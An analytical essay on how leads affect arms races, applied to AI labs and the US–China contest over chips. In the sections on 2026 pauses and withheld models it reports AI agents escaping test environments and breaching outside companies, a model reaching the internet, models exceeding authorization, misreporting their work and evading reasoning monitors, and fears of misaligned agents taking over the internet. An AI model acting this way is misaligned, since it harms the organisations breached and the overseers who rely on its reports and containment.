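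Britain considered a preventive attack too, if only briefly. In 1904 Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour, as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The king told him he must be mad. But German leaders took the danger seriously, and Tirpitz spoke of a "danger zone" that Germany had to pass through before its fleet was strong enough. Jonathan Steinberg describes in *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966) how a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in Kiel in 1907. Germany kept building despite the fear of attack, which was a reason to get through the danger zone quickly.

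### Slow leaders and fast laggards

Britain before 1909 and the United States before 1949 both held back while they were well ahead, which supports the view that a dominant state races less. Both sped up when the gap seemed to be closing. But their rivals did not slow down with them. The Soviet Union began its crash programme when it had no bomb, and Germany doubled its rate of warship building while Britain was cutting its own. Roussel and colleagues found the same pattern for some values in their model, with the leader slowing down and its rival not.

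Germany's retreat from the naval race is the best evidence here that a leader can discourage a rival that is behind. But Britain did this by spending heavily, so it was still racing while Germany eased off. The two countries went to war two years later anyway, mainly over events on the continent.

These cases are famous because the races were intense, and laggards that quietly give up attract less attention, so other examples could support different conclusions. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched one four months later.

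The effect of a lead is also hard to separate from other causes in these cases. Truman faced the Korean War as well as a Soviet bomb, and German leaders had to consider the Russian army as well as the British navy. Two of the three cases involve the same country and the same weapon, so they are not independent tests. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, cites three Cold War studies of arms competition, all prompted by concern that American policy relied too heavily on the idea that each side simply reacts to the other. If domestic politics or military budgets drove much of the arms buildup, the size of the lead may have mattered less than it seems.

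Emery-Xu and colleagues review studies with larger samples, which disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. Early work found that they did. Susan Sample (1997) found the same for most arms races, but not for those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals.

The leaders in all three cases were also governments, which, unlike AI companies, had no customers to lose by slowing down.

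## How have AI companies behaved when ahead and when behind?

AI companies have customers to lose, and since early 2024 the company with the best model has rarely been able to count on staying ahead for long.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on more than 50 tests into one index of how capable language models are. It also records how long each model led the index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took first place, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

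AI companies have stayed in the lead for longer than their individual models have. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, says the lead changed hands 17 times, but often one model replaced another from the same company. For example, o1 took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI was also first from 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, until at least June 2026.

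The lead was sometimes tiny, however. Epoch gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.00. In June 2026, ProPakistani had reported Claude Fable 5 ahead by one point. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and its margins of error are several points wide, so nobody can be sure which model was better. The top score rose by about 11 points between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, a gap of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress.

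No AI company has been dominant in the sense of having a lead that rivals could not soon close on their own. OpenAI came closest in 2023, but Anthropic caught up in just under a year. Epoch measures leads from release dates, though, so a company could have been further ahead internally than its index suggests.

### OpenAI's founding

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. That December, Altman, Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

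Other emails from the case show how much the founders feared a single winner. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The next year he wanted control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that Musk's plan could make him the dictator.

By then it was becoming much more expensive to compete. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and that December he put the chance of OpenAI mattering next to DeepMind and Google at zero unless it changed dramatically. He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman looked for the money, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Google's lead had discouraged Musk and pushed Altman to spend far more, which are the two responses that contest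 models predict for a laggard.

Musk and OpenAI each had reasons to publish emails selectively, because they were arguing in court about whether OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose. The founders may also have had motives they didn't write down. But Altman sent the 2015 email almost nine years before the lawsuit, and it plainly shows that a strong leader brought a new competitor into the race.

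OpenAI later attracted challengers of its own. Several senior staff left after disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google was cautious about chatbots while it was ahead. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it kept from the general public. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that the company risked more damage to its reputation than a small start-up did and was moving more conservatively. Like Arrow's monopolist, Google also had profits that a new product could replace. It earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, and a good chatbot might make those results less useful.

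OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" within three weeks. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google had called in its founders for advice, planned to show more than 20 new AI products that year and created a fast track for its ethics reviews. It also intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. A Bloomberg investigation in April 2023 reported that some employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it, and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation that found it wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI was still a top priority.

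Google spent more, released products sooner and reviewed them faster, so it showed at least two of the signs of racing. It was behind in public products but probably not far behind in research, and it had the staff and chips to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a laggard will take the most risk in roughly this position, although Bard was a greater risk to Google's reputation than to human life.

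The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had staff build ChatGPT in about two weeks, partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Anthropic already had a chatbot. It had finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If Anthropic's decision delayed the chatbot race, it did so by only a few months, because OpenAI started the race by releasing ChatGPT.

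### OpenAI's year in front

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, and spent much of the intervening time on testing and safety work. It also asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI published this forecast in a document accompanying the release, but did not wait the extra six months.

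In April 2023, a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". This is weak evidence that a company with a large lead feels able to slow down, because OpenAI kept improving and selling GPT-4 and may have lacked the chips or the methods for a successor worth calling GPT-5. OpenAI's lead also did not discourage its rivals. Google merged its two main AI laboratories that month, and xAI and Anthropic raised billions of dollars over the next year or so.

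### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help, so Anthropic first gave it to selected companies and maintainers of important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use it to find and fix vulnerabilities before criminals had a comparable model. Anthropic wrote that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

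The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is too little time to train such a model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have been close behind.

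Mythos Preview is the case here that best supports the argument that a lead makes restraint possible. No attack forced Anthropic to act, and withholding a dangerous model protects people only while nobody else sells an equivalent. By that measure, Anthropic's lead lasted little more than two weeks. It kept Mythos Preview restricted anyway, and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

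The head start may have helped defenders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of that work might have happened without Project Glasswing, since GPT-5.5 had been on sale for more than a month. Anthropic had delayed selling a model, but not the research behind it. Its staff could keep using Mythos Preview, so a rival had no reason to expect Anthropic's next model to take longer.

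### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies stopped some of their work, and OpenAI did so again in September.

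| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the training of models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks in the summer | Breaches of three organisations |
| OpenAI | Training and some uses of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
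| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced after nearly two months | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions |

OpenAI's summer pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company then resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

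OpenAI's lead does not explain this restraint well. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were about a week of progress apart on Epoch's index. At the rate of progress before that, a company that stood still for two weeks would fall behind by about 0.6 points, twice the gap between the two models. OpenAI did not stop completely, but it gave up time it could have used to defend a very narrow lead. In late April, before the July attack, OpenAI had led Anthropic by about 5 points on the same index and did not announce a pause.

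The attack may not have been the only reason for the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also links it to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework, its highest for hacking danger. OpenAI also had legal reasons to look careful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that Alabama opened an investigation into the company in August. But these pressures also came from the danger, or from the public reaction to it, not from being ahead.

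The September pause followed the same course. OpenAI was training a model in an environment meant to have no internet access, and the model got online and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found misconfigured settings and previously unknown flaws in software the company relied on. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company also decided to train its most capable models without internet access until it had better safeguards. That restriction may slow some research for much longer than the pause did.

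Both companies seem to have learned that the hazard was higher than they had thought, which, in the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, can slow a leader whatever the size of its lead. But they did not pause as part of a bargain with each other. OpenAI announced its two-week summer pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so Anthropic could not have paused in response while it lasted.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two added up to 25 days, about half the time a typical model spends at the top of Epoch's index. On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the first pause, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it was not confident enough about safety.

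### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced in late September that it would not. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work the model had done. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

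Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and still among the best models available. GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its instructions and gave unreliable accounts of what it had done, which made it less useful to business customers as well as less safe. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that was dangerous to others but excellent for paying customers.

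It is also unclear how much safer the replacement is. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, the model it had shelved, so it may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level in the company's framework for the ability to help improve AI.

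Fudenberg and Koh recount that OpenAI's Altman joined Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in supporting a call by Anthropic's Amodei to pace development, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that the new model scored 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading and while OpenAI was also raising money.

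### What the companies promised to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules about what they would do when ahead or behind. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

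If OpenAI kept this promise, a rival's lead would end the race between them, because OpenAI would join the rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival shares its values and how close the rival is. The clause also works best when one project is clearly ahead. If two companies are a week apart, each can believe that it will finish first and that the other should assist.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Anthropic was nearly level with OpenAI and describes itself as a safety company, so it might seem to be the kind of project that OpenAI pledged in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting, but OpenAI kept competing with it.

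Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if those safeguards were not ready, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

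Nineteen days before the new version of Anthropic's policy took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day, and Epoch scores those models 0.3 points apart. The old policy could have required Anthropic to stop while OpenAI carried on, but the new one allows a company in that position to keep going. OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception in 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

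Under the new policy, Anthropic would slow down if it were far enough ahead, which is in line with the argument that dominance allows restraint. But companies have seldom been far ahead since 2024, so the condition may rarely apply. A company with such a rule also has to build a large lead before it is obliged to be careful, much as the hypothetical developer Magma races first and slows down later. Because there is no agreed number of months that makes a lead "significant", a company that wants to continue can always argue that its lead is too small.

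Anthropic was more cautious than its rule required in the summer of 2026, when it stopped some training for several weeks even though OpenAI was about level with it. That pause was limited and followed breaches that Anthropic had to investigate. It does not show that the company would halt all training for many months while a close rival continued, as the old policy might have required.

### The White House Accord

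On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other computer systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor check it independently, and a board committee review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

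The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports doubts about how strict and clear its controls are. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Such a law would require audits but would not limit how fast companies train AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

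Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If every company has to pay for similar checks, a careful one loses less by testing its models properly. An auditor who found a serious fault might also delay a release, as OpenAI's own tests delayed the successor to GPT-6 Astra. But the companies do not have to publish what the auditors find, so the audits do little to help them trust each other to slow down.

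According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed with the government in December that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have their board committees meet by then. None of these commitments limits the size of a training run or how soon one model can follow another.

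The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to discuss the pace of development, but Gan notes that even meeting about standards may raise concerns under competition law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is a vice chair of the government's new task force on AI. He has warned that companies might use safety to argue for rules that form a "moat" against new competitors. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would raise the same suspicion, even if they made it because their models had become too dangerous.

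## Has the American lead slowed or sped up the contest with China?

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. If they agreed to slow down, Chinese developers could carry on, so the downside of such an agreement depends on how far behind those developers are. Estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to about a year.

### The gap in votes and in months

The smallest estimate comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses Arena's ratings to compare the best American model with the best Chinese one. The last column of the table converts each gap into an expected share of the votes, using the standard formula for these ratings. A model that is d points ahead should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

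| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (over 1,300) | ChatGLM-6B (under 1,000) | Over 300 | About 85% or more |
| February 2025 | o1 (1,405) | DeepSeek-R1 (1,400) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464) | 39 | 56% |

The approximate scores for 2023 come from Fortune (2026). Journalists usually give the March 2026 gap as 2.7 per cent, which is 39 points divided by the Chinese model's 1,464. That percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would lower the percentage to 1.6 without making any model better or worse.

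The 2023 gap probably looks larger than it was. ChatGLM-6B was small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card, and the comparison leaves out larger Chinese systems such as Baidu's Ernie Bot. The 2026 gap may look smaller than it is, because voters will have trouble telling two models apart if both can answer most of what people ask. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by adapting models to Arena without making them generally more capable.

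The American lead looks bigger when measured in months. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated a related gap, between the best models that anyone can download and the best proprietary ones, at four to eight months. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a hostile summary of the essay, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

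The seven-month gap is large compared with the gaps between American companies. At the rate Epoch's index rose between August 2025 and April 2026, seven months equals about 9 points, while OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart in June 2026.

### The gap in chips and money

The American lead is largest in resources. Kumari cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's computing power at 74 per cent. Segal gives a similar figure of 75 per cent for May 2025, although the two figures may not cover the same machines. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford's index. However, the number of data centres is a poor measure of capacity, because a large one can hold hundreds of times as many chips as a small one.

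Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* notes that China's state investment funds complicate this comparison. A Chinese developer may also get cheap land, electricity or loans from a local government, none of which would count as private investment.

A country with three quarters of the world's computing power can be only months ahead because finding a method takes more work than repeating it. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, and several duplicate each other's research. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have learned to get more out of each chip. Kumari cites data from Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, showing that Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the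 cost of American models. American models keep an advantage on the hardest tasks.

The American advantage in chips could still put the US more months ahead of China, but that has not clearly happened yet. The American lead on Arena grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026, but Stanford HAI says it fluctuated over that period.

### Open models and copied answers

Many Chinese developers publish their models' files so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The best open model on Arena in March 2026 was China's GLM-5, which scored 1,454, only 10 points below the best Chinese model, open or closed. Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, more than American ones. Kumari reports that DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens have experimented with Chinese models.

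Open models make a lead less profitable even when they don't shorten it. A business that needs only routine programming may choose a free model that is seven months behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader hesitates to slow down partly because it earns more by being ahead, so cheap open models could make slowing down less costly. They could also make it more costly, if the leader's only remaining customers need the best model and will leave as soon as someone else has it.

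Copying shortens the lead. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Suppose one developer, Alder, spends ten months discovering how to make a model reason well. Its rival, Birch, might collect enough answers from Alder's model to teach its own model much of the same skill in three months. But Birch can copy only what Alder has released, so distillation helps Birch more with catching up than with overtaking.

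OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and neither could show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

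A leader can respond by restricting access to its best models. No Chinese company could distil Claude Mythos Preview through an ordinary account while Anthropic limited it to selected partners. This protects the lead but also hides it, and a hidden gap in missiles did not reassure anyone in the 1950s. Anthropic has also tried to exclude Chinese customers. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that since September 2025 the company had refused service to firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions.

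### Five changes in chip policy

The main American attempt to preserve the lead began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules have changed repeatedly since.

| Date | American decision | Consequence for Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, which exchange data with each other more slowly |
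| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July to August 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Nvidia agrees to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow the more powerful H200 | The government is to receive 25 per cent |

The reversals reflect two ideas about how to stay dominant. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Trump announced the H200 decision six days later. Officials who favoured sales, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, argued that Chinese developers would remain dependent on American technology if they could buy it, and would otherwise turn to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips.

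### Evidence that the controls slowed China

Chinese developers have complained about the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Although a developer has some reason to exaggerate such a handicap, because it makes the results look more impressive, Liang said this before DeepSeek was famous and had nothing obvious to gain from it.

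The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, that the training kept failing, and that the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and fell behind schedule. American controls and Chinese policy both contributed to the delay, since DeepSeek might not have tried to switch without pressure from its own government.

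According to Bloomberg, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on its next generation of models. He put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Alibaba still kept competing, perhaps because it can sell a second-best model.

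### Evidence that the controls spurred China

People on the other side usually cite DeepSeek's releases. The company trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slow connections between them. They also redesigned the model so that it needed less memory while producing text. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars because investors feared developers would need fewer chips than expected.

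This shows that Chinese engineers could do a great deal with restricted chips, but not that the restrictions made them do it. The H800 was legal to export until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success was partly due to a gap in the first version of the rules. Any developer benefits from lower costs, and DeepSeek might have looked for the same savings with better chips. It also published its methods, so American companies could use them with far more computing power. That is one reason Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from many investors, writing that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important" in an essay he discussed with ChinaTalk.

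The growth of China's chip industry is stronger evidence that the controls provoked a response. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor that many American officials had thought its suppliers couldn't yet produce in quantity. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up the third round of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds combined.

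But China was already increasing its spending on chips before 2022. The first round of the fund, in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, had about 204 billion. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have had about 300 billion yuan. On that crude projection, only about 44 billion of the third round's 344 billion is above the earlier trend. Even the second round may have been partly a response to American restrictions, because the Trump administration had restricted sales to Huawei a few months earlier.

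When the United States let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. A government that wanted only the fastest AI progress that year would have welcomed the chips. China seems to have accepted slower progress for a while in order to build an industry that the United States can't cut off.

As in the contest between Alder and Birch, export controls raise the laggard's costs but may also raise its stakes, if they convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to keep their country behind. Chinese companies could then have worse models than they would have had without the controls, while their government spends more and trusts the United States less. In that case, the controls would have slowed the race as measured by the quality of Chinese models but sped it up as measured by spending.

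### What a fair comparison would need

Epoch estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, but this does not show whether the controls lengthened or shortened the American lead, because nobody can observe what Chinese AI would look like without them. If Chinese models would otherwise have been four months behind, the controls lengthened the lead by three months. But the controls shortened it by three months if Chinese models would have been ten months behind without them, because plentiful chips would have given engineers less reason to find better methods.

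A before-and-after comparison would not help much because the export rules changed too often and each change took effect gradually. Chinese companies still had the chips they had bought earlier, and some smuggled chips or rented computing power in foreign data centres. A better test would compare Chinese developers with different access to Nvidia chips during the same period, after adjusting for funding and staff, but companies don't publish enough about their chips for outsiders to do this well.

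The answer may also change over time. An export ban takes effect within weeks, while a domestic chip industry takes many years to build. The controls could therefore lengthen the American lead for most of a decade and then shorten it. If the dangerous stage of AI development comes early, that trade-off might favor the United States. If it comes late, China could by then no longer need anything the United States could threaten to withhold.

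The debate about export controls is mostly about how fast China develops AI, and there is much less evidence about how carefully it does so. Data on chips and test scores don't show whether Chinese developers take more risks because they are behind. A company short of computing power might skip safety tests to save it, or it might release models more slowly and have more time to test each one.

### Winning and pacing

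The American government describes its aim as victory and hasn't treated its lead as a reason to slow down. The White House named its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Trump said in the same period that the United States was ahead. He also called warnings about AI safety a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*.

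American fear of losing to China does not seem to depend much on the size of the gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used that fear since 2017 to argue for military contracts and against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In June 2023, when GPT-4 was more than 300 points ahead of the best Chinese model on Arena, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk from AI. People who benefit from describing the American lead as fragile have a reason to do so however large it is, although some of them may sincerely believe it is fragile.

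In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues for using the American lead to slow AI development. He says that gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks earlier calls for a pause made less sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now has specific uses for the extra time, and says that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

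Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months, so American companies can't gain an extra year or two simply by letting China draw level. They would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too, and he proposes both. He would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, prevent smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and distillation. Kumari reports that he expects these measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he also fears that a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, and new export controls might do little in that time.

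Amodei outlines four levels of ambition for agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He thinks any agreement must either be reliably verifiable or be narrow enough that cheating would not give a country an existential military advantage. A general limit on the speed of development would be hard to achieve on those terms because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

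Several critics think the two halves of Amodei's plan conflict. The New Indian Express points out that the plan would have the United States slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while a laggard rushes to overtake. On its reading, the laggard stops rushing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence about sharing information on AI incidents with Beijing. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. China might attack, or it might develop AI faster.

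Amodei could reply that China is already developing AI as fast as it can, so tighter controls would take away chips without making it try any harder. China's spending on domestic chips and its reluctance to buy the H20 make that doubtful.

In his second essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has unilaterally taken two steps. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, and it has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months over China, but it could be Anthropic's entire lead over an American rival, if it has one. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

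Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. If Chinese laboratories did not wait, four such delays could set American companies back eight to 12 months, about as long as their lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because American researchers could keep using their previous models during each delay.

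### How China reads American restraint

Chinese officials have from the beginning described the controls as an attempt to keep their country down. The day after the first rules came out in October 2022, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Chinese state media made the same charge against Amodei's call to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, as calling it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

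The accusation is easy to understand, because Trump wants to win the race and Amodei wants to slow it, but both want the United States to stay ahead. Amodei would even restrict chips more strictly than Trump has. A Chinese official who took both at their word could conclude that American restraint would begin only once China was too far behind to matter. Anthropic writes that the United States mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage or making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objects to Amodei's choice of words and doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it authoritarian and a grave danger.

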